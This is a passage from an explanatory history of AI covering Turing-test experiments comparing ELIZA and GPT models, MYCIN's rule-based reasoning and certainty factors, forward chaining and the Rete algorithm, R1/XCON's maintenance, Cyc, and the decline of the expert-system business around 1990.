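| GPT-5, with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | not tested |

In the five-minute games, judges correctly picked the real person over ELIZA 77% of the time, but over GPT-4.5 with a persona only 27% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The persona was a set of written instructions to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. Jones and Bergen don't think the instructions make the models' success any less real, since ELIZA's behaviour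 also comes from instructions that people wrote.

Judges picked ELIZA over a real person as the human in 31 of 133 five-minute games, even though the conditions were unfavourable to it. These judges were asking questions to catch a machine, while Weizenbaum's users had agreed to act as patients. The program was also a modern Python version based on the DOCTOR script, not the code recovered in 2021.

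Two earlier experiments gave each judge a single partner, either a person or a program. In the first, which *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes, judges on a public website took ELIZA for a human in 22% of 171 games, compared with 20% for the best version of GPT-3.5 and about 50% for the best version of GPT-4. Open Culture's *Before ChatGPT, There Was ELIZA* (2024) reported that ELIZA had beaten GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, though the gap was only two percentage points. For the second, a controlled experiment with 500 participants, Jones and Bergen revised the instructions given to the models. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 rose to 50% and GPT-4 scored 54%, while ELIZA stayed at 22%.

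Judges also often mistook people for machines. They correctly identified humans only 66% of the time in the public experiment and 67% in the controlled one. Jones and Bergen suggest that as programs improve, judges more readily suspect that anyone might be a machine.

In the controlled experiment, judges who caught ELIZA mostly explained their verdicts by pointing to its unnatural replies and its failure to follow the conversation. In the three-party games, the reasons that most often went with correct verdicts included how a witness handled questions. One judge complained that a witness "always asks question back", a habit DOCTOR has.

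Judges who chose ELIZA over a real person often did so because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One said "they were sarcastic", and another didn't think an AI would be so rude. In the public experiment, some judges thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI. People had come to expect long, helpful answers from language models, so ELIZA's curt replies looked human by comparison. Weizenbaum had worried about almost the reverse, because his users supposedly saw understanding where there was none. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that some judges may also have been careless.

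A program's score therefore depends partly on what its judges think people and machines are like. ELIZA's rules haven't changed since the 1960s, but a judge who had never met a chatbot would have had no reason to treat its rudeness as a sign that it was human. This also helps explain why judges chose GPT-4.5 more often than real people, since it matched their idea of a person better than many of the people did. Only 12% of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Bergen told UC San Diego that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" instead of intelligence.

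*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) found little sign that knowing the local culture helped Finnish judges when they tested a language model. Their final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Researchers have also begun to replace the human judges with language models. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tests whether these models can pick out the human in 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party experiment, some of them with ELIZA.

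## How expert systems reason from written rules

MYCIN, an expert system that researchers at Stanford University began developing in 1972, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Unlike ELIZA, it could combine a user's answers to reach a conclusion, then use that conclusion as a condition in another rule.

Doctors often have to choose a drug before the laboratory has identified the organism responsible, so MYCIN had to work with incomplete evidence. Its first rules dealt with bacteria in the blood, and later ones with meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The knowledge base grew from 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 by 1978. The inference engine that applied the rules was largely independent of their medical content, and the Stanford group reused it as EMYCIN, a tool for building other expert systems. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan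 and Shortliffe, 1984) collects nearly a decade of experiments with MYCIN and related programs.

### From the goal back to the questions

MYCIN stored its rules as LISP code and could translate them into English. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives one that amounts to this:

> If the organism stains gram-positive, and it is round, and it grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

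The Gram stain is a dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how strongly the evidence supports or opposes the conclusion. The experts who supplied the rules also chose these numbers.

MYCIN decides which rules to try by backward chaining. It starts from a conclusion that it needs and finds the rules that could establish it. The conditions of those rules become new goals, and the program works backwards in this way until it reaches something that it can only find out by asking. Every consultation starts with a single rule, RULE092, which recommends drugs if the patient has an organism that requires treatment. Shortliffe traces the first steps:

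1. To apply RULE092, MYCIN has to establish whether any organism requires treatment.
2. Under RULE090, an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease, so the program has to establish whether this one is significant.
3. Five rules bear on that. Under RULE038, an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
4. No rule can work out where the sample came from, so MYCIN asks the doctor.

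If the answer makes a condition false, the program drops the rule and skips its remaining conditions. Doctors therefore answer different questions for different patients. MYCIN prompts the doctor for laboratory results and uses its rules only if the doctor doesn't know them. It tries the rules first for matters of judgement, such as whether an organism is just a contaminant. Strict backward chaining produced questions in a somewhat arbitrary order, which annoyed doctors who expected the basic ones first, so the developers had MYCIN start with certain standard questions.

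When several rules bore on the same point, MYCIN normally tried them all, since each might add evidence. The experts therefore didn't have to put their rules in order. They also didn't have to say how a new rule connected to the old ones, because MYCIN indexed each rule by the kind of conclusion it reached. To avoid going in circles, the program skipped any rule that depended on something it was already trying to establish.

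### Answering "why" and "how"

During a consultation, MYCIN records each goal, the rules it tried and whether they succeeded. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues call this record the history tree. Each new goal sits below the rule that made it necessary. When a doctor answers a question with WHY, the program searches up the tree and prints the rule that needs the answer. HOW makes it search down the tree for the rules or typed answers that established a fact.

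The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows both commands used in the case of a real patient, a 34-year-old man with meningitis, although his doctors did not use the program to choose his treatment. In question 39, MYCIN asked whether he had been burned. The user typed WHY, and MYCIN printed RULE578. MYCIN had already established that the infection was bacterial meningitis and that no organisms were visible on the stain. Under the rule, a serious burn would then be suggestive evidence (0.5) of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The user typed WHY again, and MYCIN moved up to RULE092, because it was identifying likely organisms in order to choose a treatment.

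Earlier, the user had typed HOW to ask how MYCIN had established that the infection was bacterial, and received a list of seven rules. The user also used HOW to ask about the condition that the patient was more than ten days old. MYCIN's response was that the user had given the patient's age as 34 years in answer to question 2.

These explanations are faithful to the program's reasoning because they come from the rules that produced the advice, but they don't usually include the reasons for the rules themselves. Several other organisms can infect a burned patient, and *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that the rules gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The 0.5 therefore reflects both how likely the organism is and how dangerous it would be to miss. A doctor who types WHY sees the number but not the reasoning behind it.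 For some rules, the user could also print a short justification and a reference to the medical literature, if the rule's author had supplied them.

### Adding up uncertain evidence

MYCIN uses three formulas to calculate how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion:

strength of the conditions = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

contribution of the rule = the rule's certainty factor × strength of the conditions

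new total = X + Y(1 − X)

Here each c is the certainty of one condition, X is the support the conclusion already has, and Y is the contribution of another rule in its favour. Suppose a doctor is certain that an organism is gram-positive and grows in chains, but assigns a certainty of only 0.8 to its round shape. The combined certainty of the conditions is the lowest of the three, 0.8. The streptococcus rule has a factor of 0.7, so it contributes 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If a second rule contributes 0.4, the total rises to 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.736.

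The last formula is easier to understand in terms of doubt. The first rule leaves a doubt of 0.44, and the second removes 40% of what is left. Applying the rules in the opposite order gives the same result. The total certainty can get close to 1 but can't exceed it.

The numbers in the typescript fit these formulas. RULE545 has a factor of 0.75 for the bacterium *E. coli*, and the last figure listed for a bacterial infection is 0.98. Multiplying them gives 0.735, which MYCIN printed as .74. After RULE557, it printed .93, which matches the third formula if that rule also contributed 0.735.

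MYCIN treats a condition as false if its certainty is 0.2 or less, which saves the doctor from answering questions that could hardly affect the result. This cutoff caused trouble when evidence conflicted. The program originally subtracted the total evidence against a conclusion from the total in favour. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total in favour to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just below the cutoff. In about 1977 the group adopted a new formula for combining a positive number with a negative one:

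(X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|))

In the same example, the result is now 0.199 / 0.2 = 0.995. The developers replaced the old formula because they had noticed that it sometimes led to wrong conclusions. They did not calculate the new one from past cases.

### The objection from probability theory

Certainty factors were meant to avoid the difficulties of using probabilities. Medical programs based on Bayes' rule needed more data than researchers usually had, and they often assumed that symptoms were statistically independent. Critics replied that MYCIN made similar assumptions without stating them.

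In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), Adams showed that much of the certainty factor method was equivalent to ordinary probability theory with independence assumed. This limits the factors an expert can consistently choose. Suppose 1 patient in 11 has a disease, and a finding with a factor of 0.7 raises the probability to 8 in 11. If a second finding is independent of the first, both among all patients and among those with the disease, its factor can't be higher than about 0.04, because anything more would push the probability above 1. An expert who picks factors one rule at a time is unlikely to notice this limit.

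Adams also found that certainty factors could rank two diagnoses in the wrong order. As originally defined, a certainty factor measures the share of the existing doubt that the evidence removes. Evidence that raises one disease's probability from 80% to 90% halves the doubt, which gives a factor of 0.5. If the same evidence raises another disease's probability from 20% to 80%, it removes three-quarters of the doubt, which gives 0.75. The second disease has the higher factor even though the first is still more likely.

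Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, shows how to convert a positive certainty factor into a likelihood ratio, which states how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − certainty factor)

The contributions of 0.56 and 0.4 become ratios of about 2.27 and 1.67. Multiplying them gives 3.79, which converts back to 0.736. MYCIN's formula for supporting evidence therefore in effect multiplies ratios, as the spam filter does for different words, and it also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Heckerman's earlier paper, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), found that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them, and proposed redefining the factors to fit the formulas.

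The formula counts evidence more than once when it isn't independent. One of Heckerman's examples concerns radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people died after the Chernobyl disaster. If each report has a factor of 0.7, the total is 0.973. The formula gives 0.973 even if all three reports came from the same source, in which case the total should be much lower.

In another example, one rule takes a burglar alarm as evidence of a burglary, and a second takes an earthquake as evidence that the alarm has gone off. When the radio reports an earthquake, the rules make it more certain that the alarm has gone off, and so increase the evidence for a burglary. A sensible person would think a burglary less likely, since the earthquake explains the alarm. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary doesn't solve the problem, because that rule would also apply when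 no alarm had sounded.

These examples weaken one of the main reasons for writing knowledge as separate rules. Heckerman and Horvitz argue in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* that people can write uncertain rules separately, but the rules are rarely independent in meaning. How much one piece of evidence should count often depends on what else is known.

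Shortliffe, who had helped create certainty factors, later criticized them too. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman recommend belief networks, which represent how facts depend on one another and use probability theory to calculate the consequences. In a belief network, news of an earthquake can make a burglary less likely, but only if an alarm has gone off that either event could have triggered.

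### How much did the exact numbers matter?

The MYCIN group knew about many of these problems before Adams's paper appeared. They kept certainty factors partly because the program gave good advice anyway. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper used ten meningitis cases to test how much that advice depended on the exact numbers. They rounded all the factors in the rules to coarser and coarser scales. On a five-step scale, for example, every positive factor became 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports the results.

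| Steps between 0 and 1 | Cases with a different list of likely organisms (of 10) | Cases with a different treatment (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even when the values from 0 to 1 were reduced to 0, 0.5 and 1, seven of the ten patients would have received the same treatment. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, and often only one rule bore on a conclusion, so errors had little chance to build up. One drug can also work against many organisms, so a mistake about the organism may not affect the prescription. Adams likewise thought short chains and simple hypotheses probably explained MYCIN's success, but warned that the method would do worse in many other fields.

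The test is good evidence that imprecision in the experts' numbers did little harm. It is weaker evidence against Heckerman's objection, because every version combined evidence with the same formulas. Rounding 0.7 to 0.8 does not reveal whether MYCIN has counted the same evidence twice. The ten cases show only that any such errors did not depend much on the exact certainty factors.

The numbers also needed some tuning. Victor Yu, a doctor who wrote many of the meningitis rules, used small factors such as 0.05 and 0.1 so that several weak clues could together pass the 0.2 cutoff. A colleague wrote in a 1976 email that Yu adjusted the factors of various rules while looking for a scale that worked. After that he left the factors alone, and if MYCIN gave a poor answer, he looked for missing information to add. Clancey objected that some clues might make no sense together, even if each had a reasonable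 factor by itself.

### Reasoning forwards from facts

Forward chaining starts from the known facts and applies rules to see what follows. It suits tasks in which the program has to act on facts as they arrive. XCON, an expert system that configured computer orders, used forward chaining. *Rete* (Forgy, 1982) describes a repeated cycle in which the program finds every rule whose conditions match the current facts, chooses one, carries out its actions and starts again. It stops when no rule applies.

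An invented program for a shop's deliveries has three rules:

1. If an order contains glass, mark it as fragile.
2. If an order needs a carrier, book the ordinary van and remove the note that it needs a carrier.
3. If an order needs a carrier and is fragile, book the specialist courier and remove the note that it needs a carrier.

A clerk enters two facts about an order, first that it needs a carrier and then that it contains glass. When more than one rule applies, the program chooses the one that uses the newest fact. It never applies a rule twice to the same facts.

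| Cycle | Rules that apply | Rule chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | The order is now fragile |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 | The courier is booked and the order no longer needs a carrier |
| 3 | none | none | The program stops |

If the clerk had entered the facts in the opposite order, the program would have picked rule 2 first and sent the glass in the ordinary van. The author could prevent this by giving rule 1 a higher priority. Another common method is to prefer the rule with the most conditions, so that special cases override general ones. That would pick the correct rule in cycle 2 but leave a tie in cycle 1, where both rules have one condition. MYCIN mostly avoids the problem because its rules add evidence and don't usually take actions that prevent other rules from applying.

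### How Rete avoids rechecking every rule

The simplest way to find the matching rules is to compare every rule with every fact on every cycle. This is slow when there are hundreds of each. Forgy reports that some systems spent more than 90% of their running time on matching. Most of this work repeats earlier comparisons, because one cycle may change only a fact or two.

Forgy's Rete algorithm saves the results of earlier comparisons and processes only the facts that have changed. Before the program runs, the algorithm turns the rules' conditions into a network of small tests. Facts enter at the top, and each test passes on only those that satisfy it. If two rules share a condition, they can share the test. In the delivery program, rules 2 and 3 would share the test for orders that need a carrier.

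Further down, the network combines facts that a rule requires together. Rule 3 applies only when the same order is fragile and needs a carrier. The joining point stores the facts that reach it from each side, so when the clerk enters the order, it stores the fact that the order needs a carrier. After rule 1 marks the order as fragile, that new fact passes down the network and is matched with the stored one. The network then adds rule 3 to the list of rules that apply, without checking any other order again.

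Removing a fact works in much the same way. When rule 3 removes the note that the order needs a carrier, a message marked with a minus sign follows the same path through the network. It deletes the stored copies and takes rules 2 and 3 off the list for that order.

Rete therefore uses extra memory to save time, and it helps most when few facts change between cycles. Forgy first described the algorithm in 1974, and developers of rule engines still refer to it. Apache KIE's *Papers*, a reading list on rule engines and decision automation, begins with his 1982 article.

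### Testing MYCIN against doctors

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared MYCIN with doctors on ten meningitis cases. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked the cases from hospital records. All were hard to diagnose, and they included viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections.

For each case, the researchers collected ten prescriptions. One came from MYCIN, and one was the treatment the patient had actually received. The others came from five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow in the same field, a resident (a junior hospital doctor) and a medical student. These eight people all worked from the same written summaries as MYCIN. Eight specialists from other institutions then wrote their own recommendations and rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written which, or that one prescriber was a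 computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if a specialist considered it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which most specialists accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Stanford specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
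| Stanford specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Stanford specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Stanford specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Stanford specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, ten points less than MYCIN. But the best of them was only two ratings behind it, which is too small a gap to show that the program was better than a good specialist. A fairer conclusion is that MYCIN performed about as well as the specialists on these cases.

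The outside specialists often disagreed with one another, which helps explain the winner's seemingly low acceptance rate of 65%. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the eight specialists prescribed penicillin. The other four would have added a second drug and rated penicillin alone as unacceptable.

The treatment the patients actually received also covered every treatable organism, but often used more drugs. Their doctors prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN was more selective, which matters because unnecessary antibiotics can have toxic effects and encourage further infections.

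Blinding the raters was especially important because Yu and several other members of the MYCIN team ran the study. An earlier evaluation on blood infections was harder to interpret, partly because it was not blinded. The new study's main weakness was that it covered only ten cases. Yu and colleagues kept the number low because each specialist had to work through every complicated history and rate 100 prescriptions. They deliberately chose difficult cases, so the results don't show how MYCIN would have done on an ordinary run of patients. The study also didn't assess the program's advice on further tests.

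### Why MYCIN never entered routine use

Despite these results, MYCIN never became part of routine medical care. Yu and colleagues showed that it could choose suitable drugs from a prepared summary, but not that doctors would want to use it or that their patients would do better. They also listed cost and legal questions as unresolved. For example, a hospital would have had to decide who was responsible if a doctor followed bad advice.

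Using MYCIN also took a lot of effort. In the consultation about the 34-year-old man, the user had to type in answers to 43 numbered questions, some of which required a whole table of results. The program ran on a large research computer and had no direct connection to hospital records. It covered only a few kinds of infection, so it could not help with most patients.

Shortliffe and Fagan (1982) wrote that MYCIN's designers knew a need for such a system "would not guarantee its acceptance by physicians". The designers had concentrated on making MYCIN give expert-level advice and explain it, and they largely succeeded at both. But its rules needed frequent changes to keep up with new research and drug recommendations, so a hospital that adopted it would have needed someone to keep updating them.

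## What it takes to write and maintain thousands of rules

A hospital that adopted MYCIN would have had to maintain almost 500 rules. By 1987 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation was running an expert system with 6,200 rules and changing about half of them every year. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began that system in 1978 as R1, though it later became better known as XCON. Its developers published their mistakes as well as their successes, so their accounts describe in some detail the work of maintaining a large set of handwritten rules.

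### How experts' knowledge became rules

Building an expert system's knowledge base is called knowledge engineering. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits the term to Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford. A knowledge engineer, usually a programmer, interviews an expert, turns the answers into rules and shows the expert what the program does with them. Shortliffe had a working version of MYCIN early on, so at each meeting the doctors who supplied its first rules could see the consequences of what they had said.

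Typing a rule into MYCIN was easy. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book on the system, gives an example from 1974. The user enters four conditions in near-English, such as "it is anaerobic", and the conclusion that the organism is probably a bacteroides. The program prompts for a certainty from 1 to 10, and the user types 9. MYCIN then prints its own version of the rule, with a certainty factor of 0.9, for the user to approve.

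Finding out what the rules should say took far longer than writing them. After each change, the engineer reran old cases to check that nothing had gone wrong and took any problems back to the expert. The expert then tried new cases until the program made another mistake, which led to more rules. The Stanford group ran batches of test cases overnight and recorded every difference in the advice. Buchanan and Shortliffe still considered the time this cycle took one of the main problems in building an expert system.

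Feigenbaum and his colleagues had met the same problem in DENDRAL, a program begun in the mid-1960s to work out the structure of chemical compounds. DENDRAL relied more on specialised knowledge of chemistry than on general methods of reasoning. A program like that is limited by the knowledge people manage to put into it, and this limit is called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. A faster computer or a better inference engine doesn't help much if the expert's knowledge hasn't been written into the program.

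The work is difficult partly because the engineer starts out knowing little about the subject, and the words an expert uses with a beginner are usually too imprecise for a program. Experts also leave things out without realising it, as McDermott discovered at Digital.

### Configuring computers at Digital

Digital let customers choose from a long list of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. A typical VAX-11/780 had about 90 components. Somebody had to check that each order was complete, add any missing parts, and decide where everything went and which cables would connect it. Digital had already tried several times to write a conventional program for this job, and failed.

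*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a program of the same name that used forward chaining. It needed a database of about 420 components, with an average of eight facts for each, and rules for how the components could fit together. One rule puts an available power supply into the free space for it in a cabinet. Another applies only when the power supply is for a unibus adaptor, and installs a particular regulator as well. When both rules apply, R1 uses the second because it has more conditions.

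McDermott spent five or six days learning the basics from Digital's staff, studied two manuals and wrote a first version of R1. The experts could easily describe the main steps of the job, which they tended to put in the form "do this, unless that", but they were bad at listing the exceptions. When McDermott pressed them for anything he had missed, they usually assured him there was nothing. Once R1 began processing orders, the experts would, in his words, "look at the output, look at me strangely", and ask how it could have done that. The missing condition usually seemed obvious once they had explained it.

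McDermott suspected that people who configure computers store their knowledge in a form that makes it hard to recall the conditions for an action when given only the action. He also admitted that he might have been bad at asking. Either way, he learned things from R1's mistakes that his questions had not drawn out. For each mistake, he found the rule responsible and asked the expert what R1 should have done. Sometimes he only had to copy the rule and add a condition. More often the right decision depended on information that R1 didn't have, so he also had to write rules to gather it. Over about four months, the number of configuration rules grew from fewer than 200 to 480. R1's other rules did general work such as counting and printing.

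Most of this growth came from rules for unusual cases. In a sample of 20 orders, a typical order used only 44% of R1's rules, excluding those that printed the results. About a third of the rules were used on every order, and another third on none. A rule that is never used in testing could be badly wrong without anyone finding out.

| Date | Approximate number of rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
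| September 1979 | 750 | Corrected with the experts' help |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten |
| December 1980 | 850 | New functions and more corrections |
| 1987 | 6,200 | In use for seven years |

The number of rules fell in 1980 because McDermott and three colleagues rewrote the program. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* (1981) that adding rules one at a time had left R1 with a lot of repetition, and with groups of rules where one general rule would have done. Fixing these problems eliminated about 150 rules. The rewrite took four person-months, longer than the original prototype, and McDermott expected the program to need rewriting again.

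### Testing R1 on real orders

In October and November 1979, six experts checked R1's work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix and nearly all at a finer level of detail than human configurers worked out. Digital decided the program was good enough to use. Over the next few months, experts examined more than 300 further orders and rejected nine configurations, about 3%.

The results then got much worse. Between May and December 1980, Digital's assembly plants reported problems with about 40% of the orders that R1 processed. McDermott says the reports divided fairly evenly among wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in entering the order, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. The first three were faults in R1's data or rules, and if each report concerned a different order, they affected about 24% of orders. Digital had expected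 R1 to get at least 90% of orders right.

McDermott thought the problems arose because R1 had so far processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. That is plausible, since the program had spread to all of Digital's US assembly plants and the average order had become more complex. The two sets of figures also measure different things, because experts judged the earlier configurations and plant staff reported the later problems. But the 1980 reports show that Digital could learn little from a test on 50 orders about how R1 would handle later ones.

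Some of the trouble came from rules that worked as intended. R1 always added missing parts to an incomplete order, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that this made it less useful. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and the plant would normally assemble what it could while it asked the customer about the rest, but R1's diagrams included parts nobody had ordered. The developers had to make R1 configure each of these orders a second time, leaving out the components that depended on missing parts. Interviews with configuration experts had not revealed this need because it arose from how the plants worked.

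### The people behind the program

R1 finished its first formal test after less than a year of one person's work on the rules. Digital then set up a 12-person group to look after it. Five maintained and extended the program, three collected component data, three worked on how the rest of the company would use it, and one managed the group. Each programmer took about three months to become proficient in OPS5, the language the rules were written in. McDermott wrote that most of the effort had little to do with AI and went into helping a growing number of people at Digital understand the program and work with it.

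Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly a dozen rules every working day. They describe XCON's performance as satisfactory but say it was becoming increasingly hard to change. Digital was writing a successor in RIME, a new rule language it had created, mainly to make maintenance easier.

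Digital thought all this work was worth the money. According to a course text from the University of Auckland, the company spent many millions developing XCON and claimed that it saved about $40 million a year by preventing mistakes in orders. That estimate depends on how many mistakes people would have made without the program, but Digital did keep investing. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), by members of the company's expert systems team, reviews a decade of work that had produced a group of configuration programs.

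### How one rule can change what another does

The invented program for a shop's deliveries shows why a large set of rules becomes hard to change. Suppose it now finishes marking orders before it books a carrier, and if several booking rules apply, it uses the one with the most conditions. Rule 1 marks orders that contain glass as fragile. Rule 2 books the ordinary van, and rule 3 books the specialist courier if the order is fragile. A new rule 4 adds padding to anything fragile.

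The shop starts selling paint, and some tins arrive dented. A clerk adds rule 5, which marks orders containing paint as fragile. The tins now get padding, but rule 3 also depends on the fragile mark, so the paint starts going by expensive courier. The clerk therefore adds rule 6, which books the ordinary van if an order needs a carrier, is fragile and contains paint. Rule 6 has more conditions than rule 3, so it takes priority, and orders containing both paint and glass also go by van.

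| Order | Before rule 5 | With rule 5 | With rules 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | Courier | Courier | Courier |
| Paint | Van | Courier | Van |
| Glass and paint | Courier | Courier | Van |

Some glass now travels in the van, although the clerk never edited the rule about glass. A separate mark for padding would have avoided the problem, but a clerk would have thought of it only if they knew that "fragile" also decided the carrier. Six rules form 15 pairs in which the two rules might interfere with each other, and XCON's 6,200 rules formed about 19 million.

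The MYCIN group at first assumed that an expert could add rules without looking at the others. Buchanan and Shortliffe report that some experts needed to see similar rules before they could choose a certainty factor, and sometimes had to understand how the program would use a rule. MYCIN's developers later added a check that compared each new rule with existing rules that reached conclusions about the same thing. The check caught rules that drew conflicting conclusions from the same conditions, and rules that repeated part of another. It would not have caught the problem with the paint, because none of the shop's rules contradict each other in that way.

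R1 reduced interference between rules by dividing the job into small subtasks, with an average of about eight rules each. A rule could apply only while the program was working on its subtask, so a bad change to one rule usually affected only a few others. McDermott found these side effects rare in 1980, when R1 had fewer than 900 rules.

*Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the MYCIN book, describes another obstacle. MYCIN's rules all had the same form, whether they recorded a definition, a cause, a statistical pattern or a rule of thumb, so someone revising the knowledge base could not tell from a rule alone which kind it was. The difference matters because a pattern of infection at one hospital may change within a year, while a definition may stay correct for decades. The MYCIN group concluded that separating these kinds of knowledge would make a system easier to maintain.

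### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

Expert systems also tend to fail abruptly just outside their subject, a weakness known as brittleness. If the invented shop sells a live goldfish in a glass bowl, the program will pack the bowl in padding and book the specialist courier. None of its rules mention animals, so it will do nothing to keep the fish alive and won't flag the order as unusual. MYCIN was similarly limited to the 120 organisms on its list. The MYCIN group recommended its methods for narrow problems with a limited vocabulary, where such gaps would matter less.

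Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, wanted to fill the gaps in programs' everyday knowledge. He gave the example of a program for diagnosing skin diseases that, given a description of a rusty car, would conclude that it had measles. People avoid such mistakes because they know countless ordinary things that no expert would bother to mention. In 1984, Lenat started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, to write this knowledge down. The company Cycorp took over the project in the mid-1990s.

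Cyc's staff took sentences from newspapers and encyclopaedias and asked what the writers had assumed readers already knew. They then wrote those assumptions in a formal logical language. Because statements that are true in one setting can be false in another, they divided the knowledge base into contexts called microtheories. For example, vampires exist in a microtheory for the novel *Dracula* but not in one for everyday life. Lenat hoped Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading.

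In 1986 Douglas Lenat, who led the Cyc project, estimated that it would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. Yuxi Liu, who published a critical history of Cyc in 2025, puts the totals after four decades at about 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The labour was nearly six times Lenat's estimate. The rule counts may not be strictly comparable, since many of Cyc's entries are simple facts.

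Cycorp has sold Cyc to businesses and government agencies. One of its best-known projects, with the Cleveland Clinic, let medical researchers query patient databases without writing database code. Shortly before Lenat died in 2023, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Cyc had an advantage over language models because it could show every step of its reasoning. They proposed combining the two.

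Critics have long complained that Cycorp published too little for outsiders to judge how well Cyc worked. Liu considers the project a failure and a strong argument against trying to reach general intelligence by writing knowledge down by hand, since Cyc never began learning mostly for itself. The evidence supports this harsh verdict on Lenat's original goal. A project with the Cleveland Clinic may have been useful, but it doesn't show that millions of everyday facts were needed, since a conventional expert system might have served the researchers just as well. Language models have meanwhile acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, though without Cyc's explicit chains of reasoning.

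### Why the business collapsed around 1990

By the mid-1980s, companies were selling expert systems, tools for building them and special computers to run them. Within about ten years, many of these companies had closed or moved into other work. Some people blame exaggerated promises, the failure of the special computers and the cost of maintaining rules. Others argue that the technology became part of ordinary software more than it failed.

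Researchers worried about the promises while business was still growing. At a 1984 conference panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale University described "deep unease" among experienced AI researchers despite the commercial activity. John McDermott, R1's creator, was on the same panel. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) compared the "unrealistic expectations" of the time with what had happened in actual projects.

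Even the number of working expert systems was unclear. *Expert Systems* (1985), the text of a Computer History Museum exhibit, says that industry was using several hundred. But in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) describe theirs as one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever gone into operation. Neither source explains the basis for its claim. Both may be roughly right if many companies were trying out expert systems but few used one every day.

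Low expectations helped R1. John McDermott wrote that few people at Digital believed in it early on, and that no one turned against it because it rarely did less than they expected. If they had been promised more, R1 might not have survived the problem reports of 1980.

The failure of the special computers explains less. Companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. made expensive computers designed to run LISP, the language of MYCIN and much other AI software. By the late 1980s, cheaper general-purpose machines could run it well enough, and both companies eventually went bankrupt. But cheaper computers should have helped anyone who wanted to run an expert system. Digital never needed the special machines for R1, which ran on the company's own VAX computers. An average order at first took about 15 minutes. Forgy rewrote OPS5's interpreter in BLISS, a conventional programming language,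 and early timings suggested that this would cut the wait to about a minute and a half.

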